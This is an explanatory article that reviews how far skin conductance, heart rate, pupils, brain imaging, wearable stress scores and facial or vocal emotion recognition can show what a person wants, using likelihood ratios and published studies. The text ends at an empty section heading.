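# Physiological, affective and neural signals as evidence of what a person wants

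## What would make a bodily signal evidence of a want?

People usually find out what someone wants by asking, or by watching what that person picks. Bodily signals offer another way. A bodily signal is any measurement of the body or brain used in place of what a person says, such as how much a palm sweats, how fast a heart beats or which parts of a brain are active. Consumer researchers have taken such measurements since the 1960s. *Beyond Self-Report* (Bell, Vogt and colleagues, 2018), a review of the methods, gives the usual reason, which is that people are sometimes unable or unwilling to say what they prefer. Self-report, meaning what people say or mark on a questionnaire about their own feelings or wants, is of limited help in either case.

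If a watch records its wearer's heart speeding up while a holiday offer is on their phone, one possible explanation is that they want the holiday. Software that pairs the two records might conclude this, but the wearer may instead have just climbed the stairs, finished a strong coffee or received a message from their employer. The price may have shocked them, or the picture of the aeroplane may have reminded them of a frightening flight. They may also be making the mental effort to work out whether the dates clash with a school term. Some of these explanations have nothing to do with the offer, and others involve disliking something about it.

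Suppose, though, that longing for the beach really is the cause. It is still unclear what follows, because "wants" is an ambiguous word.

### Four senses of "wants"

To say that the wearer wants the holiday may mean any of the following:

- The wearer feels drawn to it, in the sense of a pull felt at that moment.
- The wearer enjoys it, or would enjoy it: the experience is pleasant while it lasts.
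- The wearer would choose it, given the real price and the real alternatives.
- The wearer endorses it, which is to say accepts the desire or the choice, on consideration, as one to act on. (Philosophers have rival theories of what this acceptance consists in.)

People often feel drawn to the same things they choose, enjoy and endorse, which is why ordinary speech can use the one word "want" for all four. But some of the four can be present without the others. A smoker who is trying to stop may feel strongly drawn to a cigarette and smoke it, yet get little pleasure from it and wish the craving gone. Someone who books a dental check-up chooses and endorses it without feeling drawn to it or enjoying it. Neuroscientists draw part of this distinction when they separate "wanting" from "liking".

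"This signal shows what people want" therefore contains four claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. There is also a weaker underlying claim, that the person reacted to something. A racing heart may be good evidence of a reaction, modest evidence of a pull, poor evidence of a coming purchase and no evidence of endorsement.

### Arousal, valence and the instruments

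Psychologists commonly describe feelings along two dimensions: arousal, which is how calm or excited a person is, and valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is. Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, a book on enabling computers to recognise emotion, notes that these dimensions cannot separate all the emotions, since intense fear and intense anger both combine high arousal with negative valence. The watch faces a more basic difficulty, because delight at the beach and dismay at the price could raise arousal by the same amount and differ only in valence.

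Arousal and valence are also distinct from wanting. A person can find a stranger's garden very pleasant without wanting it in any sense that leads to action, and a craving can feel unpleasant. So even if an instrument measured both dimensions perfectly, researchers would still have to infer what the person wants.

Skin conductance is the standard measure of arousal. Electrodes on the palm pass a small current through the skin, which conducts better as the sweat glands become active. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for "fight or flight", controls these glands, so people have little voluntary control over the reading. Bell and colleagues warn that the reading also changes with room temperature, humidity, caffeine, nicotine, medication, time of day and recent exercise, and that it does not easily distinguish pleasant from unpleasant excitement.

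Heart rate is easier to record outside a laboratory, and some smartwatches use heart measurements in their stress scores. But heart rate is harder to interpret, because the sympathetic branch of the nervous system speeds up the heart while a second branch, the parasympathetic, slows it. Arousal and physical effort tend to raise the rate, but attention to something new or striking tends to lower it for a while, so a wearer absorbed by the holiday offer might show a slower pulse.

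Pupils widen in dim light, during mental effort and when a person sees emotionally arousing pictures, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The cameras that measure pupil size can usually also track gaze, which indicates what a person is attending to.

Facial muscle recording, or electromyography, comes closer to measuring valence. Electrodes on the brow pick up activity in the muscle used to frown, and electrodes on the cheek pick up activity in the muscle used to smile, even when the contraction is too slight to see. The method cannot distinguish a sincere smile from a polite one, and speech or tiredness can interfere with the recording.

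Three other methods record brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses sensors on the scalp to pick up the electrical activity of large groups of neurons. It detects changes within milliseconds but locates them only roughly. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain and can locate a change to within two or three millimetres. The person has to lie in a scanner, and the signal lags neural activity by some seconds because blood responds slowly.

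Researchers do not entirely agree on which dimension each signal measures. In *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies, Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020) assign skin conductance and pupil size mainly to arousal, and heart rate and facial muscles to valence. Bell and colleagues treat heart rate as a measure of arousal, attention and effort. Since specialists interpret the same signal differently, a watch that measures only pulse provides little evidence of what its wearer wants.

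### How far a signal should change an estimate

A bodily signal can have many causes and still be evidence of a want, provided it appears more often when the want is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing how often the signal appears when the person wants the thing by how often it appears when the person does not.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people's hearts speed up in 60% of cases where they want the holiday on the screen and in 40% of cases where they do not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Using it requires a prior, which is the probability given to the want before seeing the signal. Multiplying the prior, expressed as odds, by the ratio gives new odds, which can be turned back into a probability. A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which become 1.5 to 9,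 or about 14%.

The second result surprises many people, so an example may help. Suppose 1,000 people see the offer and 100 of them want the holiday. Of those 100, 60 have racing hearts, as do 360 of the other 900. Only 60 of the 420 people with racing hearts, or one in seven, want to go. The table gives the results for some other values.

| Probability before the signal | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 2.3 | After a ratio of 10 |
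|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 91% |

The rows with low priors matter in practice because most people who see an advertisement do not want what it offers. The prior also depends on the setting. If the wearer had spent the evening searching for beach holidays, a prior of 10% would be far too low, but most of the evidence would then come from the search history rather than the heart data.

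Likelihood ratios from real data are hard to find. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, estimated one for activity in Broca's area, a brain region long associated with language, as evidence that a person is processing language. Among 3,222 experimental comparisons from a database of published brain-imaging results, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (about 8%). The ratio is 2.3, which raises a prior of 50% to 69%. Bayesian statisticians commonly call a ratio between 1 and 3 weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

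So one of the better-known pairings of a brain region with a mental function turned out to be weak. The estimate is rough because it counts published comparisons, which are not a fair sample of moments in anyone's life, and because it changes with the size of the region. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a ratio of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7. Poldrack calls reasoning from an active region back to a mental state "reverse inference", and the paper adds that inferences from behaviour, or from any other observable data, face the same limits.

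Words are observable data too, so a "yes, I'd love to" also has a likelihood ratio, which may not be high among polite people. Once a person has answered, their heart rate is useful only to the extent that it adds information beyond the answer. A signal that merely tends to accompany a spoken "yes" adds nothing once someone has heard the "yes".

Many readings can make up for a weak signal if they are independent. Five independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiply to about 7.6, which would raise a prior of 10% to about 46%. But five heart rates from someone who has just had coffee provide little more evidence than one, because the coffee affects them all. Combining different kinds of signal works better to the extent that different things disturb them. Picard reports wide agreement that no single signal is a trustworthy indicator of emotion and that patterns across several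 are needed.

### Reliability, specificity and generalisation

The two numbers in a likelihood ratio correspond to two properties of a signal, reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often the signal appears when the state is present. (The word can also mean that repeated measurements agree, but not here.) Specificity is how often the signal is absent when the state is absent. In the holiday example, both are 60%. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* uses the same two criteria to test whether a facial movement is diagnostic of an emotion.

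A signal can reliably accompany a want and still be weak evidence of it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of how often the signal occurs in people who have the want to how often it occurs in people who do not. If hearts sped up in 95% of people who wanted a holiday and in 90% of those who did not, the ratio would be barely above 1 and the signal would be nearly useless. If 5% of those who wanted the holiday gasped, and only 0.5% of those who did not, the ratio would be 10 and a gasp would be strong evidence. The absence of a gasp would mean almost nothing, since 95% of the people who wanted the holiday would not have gasped.

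It also matters whether the figures found in one group of people, in one setting, hold for other people elsewhere. An experiment at the MIT Media Lab shows why, because its results came from one person. *Affective computing: challenges* (Picard, 2003), which replies to criticisms of such work, describes how the team attached four sensors to this person in the same way each day for several weeks, recording muscle tension, skin conductance, blood flow and breathing. From these signals, a program identified which of eight emotions was present with 81% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It could also separate emotions with similar arousal and different valence, which many psychologists had thought such signals could not do.

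Picard nevertheless warned against concluding that computers can recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy. The program was trained on data from a single person and only had to choose among eight options, much as early speech recognisers only had to tell apart eight spoken digits. Even for that person, the readings for the same emotion could differ more from day to day than the readings for different emotions differed on a single day, so the program needed special adjustments.

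The wider evidence gives reason to take the warning seriously. Zaehringer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that looked for a distinct bodily pattern for each category of emotion, such as disgust, sadness or fear, and did not find one. This does not contradict the MIT result, because one person's signals may well follow a pattern that a program can learn while the next person's follow a different one. In that case, a watch would have to be trained on its own wearer, using many occasions for which the right answer was already known.

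### The label problem

The arithmetic above requires a right answer for each case, so somebody must be able to tell whether the want was present or absent. But nobody can observe a want directly, which is probably the most general difficulty in this area. Picard writes explicitly in her book that a computer does not measure an emotional state but infers it from outward signs, as another person would.

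A decoder is a statistical model that estimates a mental state or a choice from a bodily signal. To build one, researchers collect many recordings and label each one with an answer. They adjust the model until its outputs match the labels, then test it on new recordings. The accuracy score is the share of these new recordings on which output and label agree. It therefore measures agreement with the labels, which are usually the person's own ratings, a button press, a purchase or an observer's judgement.

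Bell and colleagues describe a typical experiment, in which participants looked at pictures and descriptions of two cosmetic products and rated them while researchers recorded skin conductance. The product that participants rated higher drew the larger response, and the pattern held when the same people repeated the experiment a year later. That is good evidence of a stable connection between skin conductance and stated preference. But because the ratings were the measure of preference, the experiment cannot show that skin conductance reveals what people want more accurately than the ratings do.

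Other kinds of label also have problems. In *Affective Computing for HCI* (human-computer interaction), Picard (1999) reports 81% accuracy for eight emotions using four bodily channels, but the data came from an actress expressing the emotions, so a correct answer meant the emotion she was portraying. Collections of facial photographs often rely on onlookers, and list a face as angry if most people call it angry. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* objects that there is little evidence that such faces predict what the people making them do next. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* adds that a posed face has no inner emotion to compare with the label.

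People's own words are not a fixed standard either. Picard observes that many people struggle to name what they feel, and the article compares feelings to the weather, which has names for storms and blizzards but hardly any for the ordinary states in between. People given a questionnaire with eight emotions will choose one of the eight, even if none fits.

Scoring a decoder against self-reports can rank a worse detector of wants above a better one, because the reports are sometimes wrong. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions about their wants correctly 80% of the time. A decoder that detected the want itself every time would agree with only 80% of the reports and would appear to be wrong on the rest. A decoder that had learned to predict what people say, mistakes included, could score 100%. High agreement with self-report is therefore never a reason to prefer the decoder to the self-report.

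A partial solution is to test the decoder against a further fact that is independent of both the decoder and its labels. If a decoder trained on ratings predicted next month's purchases better than the ratings did, it would have picked up something that the ratings missed, though this would be a finding about what people choose. The label or the further fact determines which sense of "wants" is being tested, so ratings of pleasure test enjoyment, while purchases test choice. Endorsement is harder to test. People buy things that they wish they did not want, so purchases cannot stand in for endorsement, and the obvious source of labels is what people say after they have thought the matter over.

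### From the pleasure meter to affective computing

The idea of measuring wants or pleasures from the body predates the equipment for doing so. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would continuously record how much pleasure a person was experiencing and plot it as a curve. The person's happiness between times *a* and *b* would be the area under the curve, or in modern notation the integral of *h*(*t*) from *a* to *b*, where *h*(*t*) is the level of pleasure at time *t*. The happiness of a whole population would be the sum of these areas for everyone in it.

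Edgeworth was trying to show that pleasure could be a quantity fit for mathematics, and had no plan to build the device. His hedonimeter agrees with "the verdict of consciousness" by definition, apart from random errors, so the question of whether it measures the right thing never comes up. He did consider the objection that other people's pleasures are less certain than one's own, and replied that more measurements could make up for their lower precision. This is correct for random errors, but more measurements don't help when the instrument responds to the wrong thing. For example, averaging the pulses of a thousand people climbing stairs would not show what they think of holidays.

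More than a century later, Picard's 1997 book turned the matter into an engineering programme. Picard defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", and complained that computers then could not even tell whether a user was pleased or displeased. The book's main example is an imagined piano tutor, a program that follows the pupil's playing and face, and perhaps heart rate, breathing and posture. The tutor may offer something harder if the pupil seems interested, or slow down and encourage a pupil who is frustrated and making many mistakes.

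Picard added that the tutor should not simply try to keep the pupil happy, or make the lesson easier whenever the pupil is upset. This is the distinction between a reaction and an endorsed want: a frustrated pupil may dislike the last ten minutes very much and still want, on reflection, to learn the piece. The sensors could detect the frustration, but the tutor would have to find out the pupil's aim some other way. The book also set a modest standard of success, which was that a computer should recognise emotion about as well as another person does, better than chance but not perfectly.

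Such systems were attractive partly because people didn't have to stop what they were doing to fill in a questionnaire. Picard pointed out in 1999 that a furrowed brow conveys confusion without any pause in the task. By then the Media Lab was already applying the idea to preferences. *A New Affect-Perceiving Interface and Its Application to Personalized Music Selection* (Healey, Picard and Dabek, 1998) presented a wearable computer meant to learn its wearer's tastes from signals that carry emotional information, so that the wearer would not have to keep choosing from a menu. The computer selected music using the wearer's stated preferences and bodily measurements that might indicate the wearer's mood.

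## What do skin, heart and pupils reveal?

A wearable that picks music to suit its wearer's mood depends on the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart, glands and gut with little conscious control. The system's sympathetic branch and its parasympathetic branch, which helps the body rest and recover, act differently on sweat, pulse and pupils.

### From an event to a reading

Suppose the phone's owner sees the holiday offer and is surprised by the low price. Within a fraction of a second, brain regions that respond to important events, including the amygdala and hypothalamus, send signals through the brainstem to the autonomic nerves.

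Only sympathetic nerves reach the sweat glands of the palm. They make the glands push salty fluid into their ducts. The fluid conducts electricity, so skin conductance rises, usually one to three seconds after the event that triggered the response. Conductance can then take up to ten seconds to fall halfway back, so the responses to two events in quick succession overlap.

The sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves both adjust the heart's own pacemaker. At rest, the parasympathetic vagus nerve holds the rate down. The heart can therefore speed up because sympathetic activity has increased or because vagal activity has decreased. If both increase at once, they partly cancel out and the pulse may hardly change. The vagus also acts faster, often within a single beat, while sympathetic nerves take several seconds.

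Parasympathetic nerves narrow the pupil by tightening a ring of muscle around it, and sympathetic nerves widen it. Bright light narrows the pupil by reflex. Arousal and mental effort widen it, partly by weakening that reflex.

The same nerves also respond to exercise, heat, caffeine and mental effort, so these affect the readings too. When someone climbs stairs, their muscles need more oxygen, so vagal activity falls and sympathetic activity rises. In a hot room, the body sweats and sends more blood to the skin to cool itself. Caffeine blocks adenosine, a substance that reduces nervous activity. Mental arithmetic can raise pulse, sweating and pupil size even in someone sitting still.

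Researchers can correct for some of these influences if they measure them. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, recorded the pupils of 51 people looking at emotional pictures and found that the pupils widened with felt arousal. But the brightness of the picture was a much stronger predictor of pupil size (a *t*-value of −17.8, against 7.5 for arousal). Researchers know the brightness of every picture in a laboratory, but the light reaching a phone user's eyes in the street changes whenever the user walks into the shade.

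### Arousal in the skin, some valence in the heart

Once such influences are under control, skin conductance follows arousal fairly well. Bos, Jentgens and colleagues (2013), in *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli*, showed 35 students film clips of about a minute each. Some were frightening, such as a scene from *The Silence of the Lambs*. Others showed exciting moments in Dutch sport, erotic scenes or uneventful landscapes.

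Skin conductance rose during both the frightening clips and the sport clips. The researchers ordered the films from most to least pleasant and tested for two patterns. A U-shape, with high readings at both ends, would suggest that the signal follows arousal, and a straight slope would suggest that it follows valence. Skin conductance showed no detectable slope. The U-shape had a partial eta squared of 0.53, which means it accounted for about 53% of the variation left after the analysis removed other sources, such as stable differences between people. That is a large effect, but it describes a trend across 35 people in readings averaged over several clips, and a phone would have to interpret one reading from one person.

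Heart rate showed the opposite pattern, with a slope of 0.32 and only a hint of a U-shape. The students' hearts slowed during every type of clip, as hearts tend to do when people pay attention. The only clear difference between types was that they slowed less during the sport. Heart rate could not distinguish a frightening scene from an uneventful landscape, so the "valence information" in this experiment only separated sport from the other clips.

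The best indicator of valence was the strength of the startle blink, which is not an autonomic signal. Bos and colleagues also played sudden bursts of loud noise and measured how hard the students blinked. They blinked hardest during the frightening clips, and the slope had an effect size of 0.41. This method would be hard to use on a phone, because few people would tolerate the noise.

The picture experiment, in which Cuve and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings after each of 56 pictures, gave similar results. Heart rate followed reported valence, while pupil size followed reported arousal and had no overall relationship with valence. However, both pupil size and skin conductance matched reported arousal more closely when people felt positive than when they felt negative. So the claim that these two signals track arousal whatever the valence is a good approximation, but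 not strictly true.

The three signals also agreed only weakly. The researchers looked for the main patterns across all the data and found one that self-reports and bodily signals shared, and a second that consisted almost entirely of bodily signals. Much of what happened in these people's bodies therefore had no counterpart in what they said they felt. This limits how much adding more sensors can help, since their readings may agree because they reflect something other than the feeling.

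### The search for bodily fingerprints

Arousal and valence are rather crude, and many researchers have hoped for something finer. The fingerprint hypothesis, as Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) call it in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, is that anger, fear and happiness each have a distinct combination of changes in heart, skin and breathing. If that were true, a device could at least identify what kind of reaction an offer had produced. The paper's alternative is that an emotion such as anger is a varied population of episodes. A person may shout, freeze or cry in anger, and the body prepares for whichever of these the person is about to do.

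To compare the two ideas, they combined 202 studies, with about 8,400 participants, in which experimenters induced an emotion in healthy adults in a laboratory. For each study they calculated how far a signal moved from its resting level, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Emotions clearly changed the body, with reliable changes in 22 of the 35 combinations of emotion and signal that had enough data. But the changes were similar across emotions. The average rise in skin conductance responses was 0.45 for anger, 0.45 for sadness, 0.48 for disgust, 0.50 for happiness and 0.61 for fear, with wide and overlapping margins of error. A response in someone's palms therefore does little to distinguish happiness from disgust, because the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Results for the same emotion also varied a great deal between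 studies, and the method of inducing it, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variation. Even supposedly neutral material raised systolic blood pressure by 0.32.

A distinct pattern might still exist in the combination of signals, so Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier to sort 241 sets of results into five emotions and a neutral category. It classified 76 of them correctly, or 31.5%. Picking among the six categories at random would give about 17%, and shuffling the classifier's own guesses would give about 20%, so the signals carried some information. But 75 of the 241 sets were anger, so labeling every set "anger" would have got 75 right. The test was also rough, because most studies had recorded only a few signals and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values.

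Individual experiments often report much better accuracy, but Siegel and colleagues explain why this does not establish a fingerprint. A classifier needs only a statistical summary that is closer to one group of cases than to another. No single case has to match the summary, just as no American family had 3.13 members, the average in 2014. They also point to two experiments that used the same films and music. Each found patterns that separated the emotions, but the patterns did not match, so a decoder built on one experiment would probably have done badly on the other's participants.

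Some researchers dispute this conclusion. The psychologist Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and judged the evidence for distinct patterns to be strong, although her review counted the most common direction of change without giving larger studies more weight. Robert Levenson has argued that the patterns exist but that laboratory emotions are too weak to reveal them. This objection is reasonable, since looking at a photograph of a snake is very different from encountering one. Siegel and colleagues found that more rigorous methods of inducing emotion mostly did not change the results, but they could not test for patterns in emotions that no laboratory had produced.

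Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) measured heart activity outside the laboratory in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*. Participants wore heart sensors for eight hours a day over about 14 days. Whenever the interval between heartbeats changed sharply and the person had not moved, a phone prompted them to describe how they felt in their own words. Among the 46 people analyzed, the software found three to eight recurring patterns of heart activity per person. The same word for a feeling typically occurred with several patterns, and a single pattern could accompany both pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

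This does not refute Levenson, because the participants' days were mostly mild. Terror and rage may still have distinct physiological patterns. But those patterns would be of little use for detecting wants, since people considering holidays, cosmetics or songs seldom feel terror or rage. Siegel and colleagues also did not include wanting among the emotions they compared.

### Three months with a watch

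Millions of people now wear sensors every day, so researchers can study ordinary feelings on a scale that no laboratory could manage. The largest comparison here is *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025). For 85 days, students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 watch and answered questions on their phones four times a day. The analyses included up to 781 students.

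The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, movement and heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies). It also gives a "body battery" score, meant to represent the wearer's energy reserves, and records how long the wearer sleeps. The researchers compared the watch's average over the half hour around each prompt with the student's answer. For sleep, they compared the night's total with the next morning's rating.

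| | Statement the student rated from 1 to 7 | Watch measure | Change in the watch measure for each extra point | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "I feel tired right now" | Body battery | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| Sleep | "Last night, I slept well" | Hours asleep | 20 minutes longer | 0.26 |

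All of these figures compare students with themselves at other times. The standardised effect is how many standard deviations the watch measure changes when the answer changes by one, so 0 would mean no relationship. Sleep shows a modest relationship, which is reasonable because people can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly. Tiredness shows a weak relationship.

The watch's stress score had almost no relation to the stress students reported. A student who went from the bottom of the questionnaire scale to the top would gain about three points out of 100 on the watch, on average, while going from morning to midday added almost 19. When time of day was left out, reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's score. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of lining up the two records in time, and the result stayed much the same.

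The students' answers may be part of the reason. They came from a single question, most students reported little stress most of the time, and the project had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. But the watch's score also has problems. Garmin does not publish the full formula, and the readings clustered at exactly 25, the highest value that still counts as "resting". Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin wants to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

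Garmin stress scores may also rise for pleasant reasons. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Van der Mee and colleagues followed 95 Dutch university students for 28 days, asking about their mood five times a day. Higher scores went with positive moods of high or moderate intensity, but not with negative moods. Scores were lower when students felt calm or relaxed, and tended to be higher when they felt enthusiastic.

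The Dutch result shows that the label "stress" on a wearable's screen can be misleading even about whether the wearer is having a good time. It doesn't show that a high "stress" score during an advertisement is a sign of enthusiasm, because the students reported their general mood, not their reaction to any particular thing. The laboratory results also give no reason to think that only pleasant feelings cause arousal.

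A more controlled comparison suggests that part of the problem is the stress score rather than heart activity itself. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, had 60 people rest and then do mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin watch and a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity. Garmin's score differed between rest and stress, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and plain heart rate did better.

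Heart rate variability alone does not solve the problem either. Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, followed 39 adults for three months. Overnight variability averaged 63.5 milliseconds when participants reported stress and 63.1 when they did not, a difference well within chance. The overnight readings may have missed stress that had passed by bedtime. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors*, the plan for a further study, reviews research that measured people during the day. That research generally finds lower variability when people feel stressed, but the relationship is often small.

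### Two meanings of "stress"

Defenders of the watches usually say they were never meant to measure feelings. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert*, a reply to headlines about the Siepe study, points out that Garmin's score refers to physiological stress. Siepe and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for their results. They cite research on the same model of watch in which heart rate and stress scores stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. The watch had presumably detected something real that those people could not have reported.

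This is a good defence of the watch as an instrument, but it limits what the watch can reveal about wants. If the score and the questionnaire measure different things, the score cannot replace the questionnaire or show that someone who denies feeling stressed is mistaken. At most it shows that the body reacted. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, said that many in the field call such data "objective", but that "there's no such thing as objective data", given measurement error and missing readings.

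The defence also depends on users understanding the distinction, which the word "stress" makes difficult. Van der Mee told VU Amsterdam that many people believe the watch's readings and may start to worry, and recommended a more neutral term.

A physiological signal that is largely independent of what people say could still reveal things they cannot report, such as early signs of illness. Researchers would have to test it against later choices to learn whether it adds anything about what people want.

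### Models fitted to one person

A signal that is weak on average can still work well for some people. The model in the Siepe study implied that the relationship between the watch's score and reported stress would be negative for about a third of students and clearly positive for some others. A decoder that learned each wearer's pattern could use these differences. Tutunji and colleagues (2023) found that wearable sensors detect momentary stress best when each reading is compared with the same person's other readings.

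Some published accuracies for such decoders are very high. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a systematic review from 2025, includes an experiment with 32 schoolteachers in which models fitted to each person classified stress with up to 94% accuracy from heart signals and 100% from skin conductance. But each teacher supplied only three labels over about two hours, for a lecture, an exam and a recovery period. A model could do well by learning to recognise the activity, since a person who is lecturing is usually standing and talking, so these results don't show that it could recognise stress in everyday life.

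Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* that most studies of such models use a single dataset and rarely test the models on other devices, people or conditions. So the high figures are compatible with the near-zero relationship that Siepe and colleagues found over three months of daily life.

A model fitted to one person can learn that this wearer's pulse is normally 58, or that their palms hardly ever sweat, and so detect when a reading is unusual for them. It still cannot separate two feelings that produce the same reading in the same body, and the recordings by Hoemann and colleagues suggest that this happens often. Tutunji and colleagues conclude that arousal has to be interpreted in its psychological context, because it occurs in both good and bad situations.

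## Can a want be read from a face or a voice?

A camera or microphone might show whether excitement is pleasant, which the watch can't. If the phone's owner smiles at the holiday offer, or says "lovely" in a warm voice, most onlookers would assume that any excitement was pleasant. Emotion-recognition systems try to make the same judgement automatically. To learn what someone wants, such a system must first infer an emotion from the face or voice, and then infer a want from that emotion.

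### How an emotion-recognition system works

The system finds the face in each frame of a video and measures how it moves, often using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). FACS, first published by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen in 1978, divides visible facial movements into numbered "action units". Unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. FACS describes only movement, so recording units 6 and 12 is not a claim that the person is happy.

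In speech, the software measures features such as pitch, loudness and speed. Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues note in *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025) that a higher pitch may indicate either excitement or stress. They consider sound most useful as an additional source of information about arousal.

A classifier then converts these measurements into an emotion word or scores for valence and arousal. Many newer systems skip measuring separate movements and assign a label directly from pixels or sound. Users can also show a picture to a general-purpose AI model and ask what the person in it feels.

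Detecting facial movements is easier than inferring a want from them. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report that software agreed with expert coders using the Facial Action Coding System more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. Accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest that used everyday images, though newer software is probably better.

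Researchers agree less about what the movements mean. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of consumer products, found that researchers used inconsistent rules to infer emotions from action units. *Reading Smiles* (2025) compared emotion ratings from GPT-4o, an AI model, with the features the model reported in each face, such as visible teeth and the position of the mouth and eyebrows, and found patterns that matched common rules of thumb about faces.

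### Whose opinion is the label?

Emotion classifiers often rely on labels supplied by outside observers. Schneider and colleagues surveyed 25 datasets labeled for valence and arousal. Thirteen used only observers' ratings, six combined them with self-reports, and six used self-reports alone.

*The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) points out that researchers can hire annotators more easily than they can collect self-reports, and can have several people rate the same moment. Annotators also judge from visible behaviour, as the model will have to. But a model that matches their ratings perfectly might only have learned what strangers would say about a face.

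*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) scored AI models on 2,500 computer-generated portraits, for which four psychology experts had rated the intensity of 40 emotions. Because the portraits don't show real people, the scores can measure how closely a model agrees with the experts, but not how accurately it reads what someone feels.

In acted recordings, the label is usually the emotion the speaker was asked to portray, as with Picard's actress. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,902 clips of Italians speaking in one of seven requested styles, such as joy, fear or neutrality. Five listeners judged each clip. Individual listeners chose the requested emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common answer among the five matched it for 79.1% of clips. The study's best classifier was tested against both the requested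 emotion and the listeners' most common answer, neither of which shows what the speaker felt. Its average success rate across the seven categories was 82.5% for the requested emotion, but only 74.6% for the listeners' answer.

Barrett and colleagues therefore advise readers of such research to replace "accuracy" with "agreement". They add that a test's format can inflate agreement. People who must choose from a short list of emotion words agree much more than people who can use their own words, because the list excludes answers such as "puzzled" or "in pain".

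### How often do angry people scowl?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings about faces and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They set four criteria for inferring an emotion from a facial movement. The movement must be reliable and specific, as already defined, and the results must hold across studies and populations. The inference must also be valid, meaning that the person is actually in that emotional state, preferably according to evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

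Barrett and her colleagues count rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for reliability and specificity, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, which falls in the weak range. At other times they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp.

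People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, but nobody has a good estimate of how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Most studies don't report this rate, and we can't calculate a likelihood ratio without it. If people who weren't angry scowled 5% of the time, the ratio would be 5 and a scowl would be moderate evidence of anger, but at 20% the ratio would be 1.25 and a scowl would be almost no evidence. The rate probably varies with the situation. Someone reading the small print of a holiday offer is likely to be concentrating, so a scowl would be especially poor evidence of anger.

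Even professional actors do not consistently produce the facial expressions expected for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined actors' portrayals of 13 emotions in response to detailed scenarios and found moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise.

Evidence on whether the patterns hold across cultures is also weak. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers have instead asked such people to interpret photographs. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat to attack, while Western psychologists associate it with fear.

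Faces are still informative, because the six emotions occur with their expected expressions more often than chance would predict. In a companion article, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argue that the six categories are too crude, and that researchers should study many more emotions using the voice, the body and the situation as well as the face. This proposal is reasonable, but a system that followed it could not work from a face alone.

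### The same data, opposite conclusions

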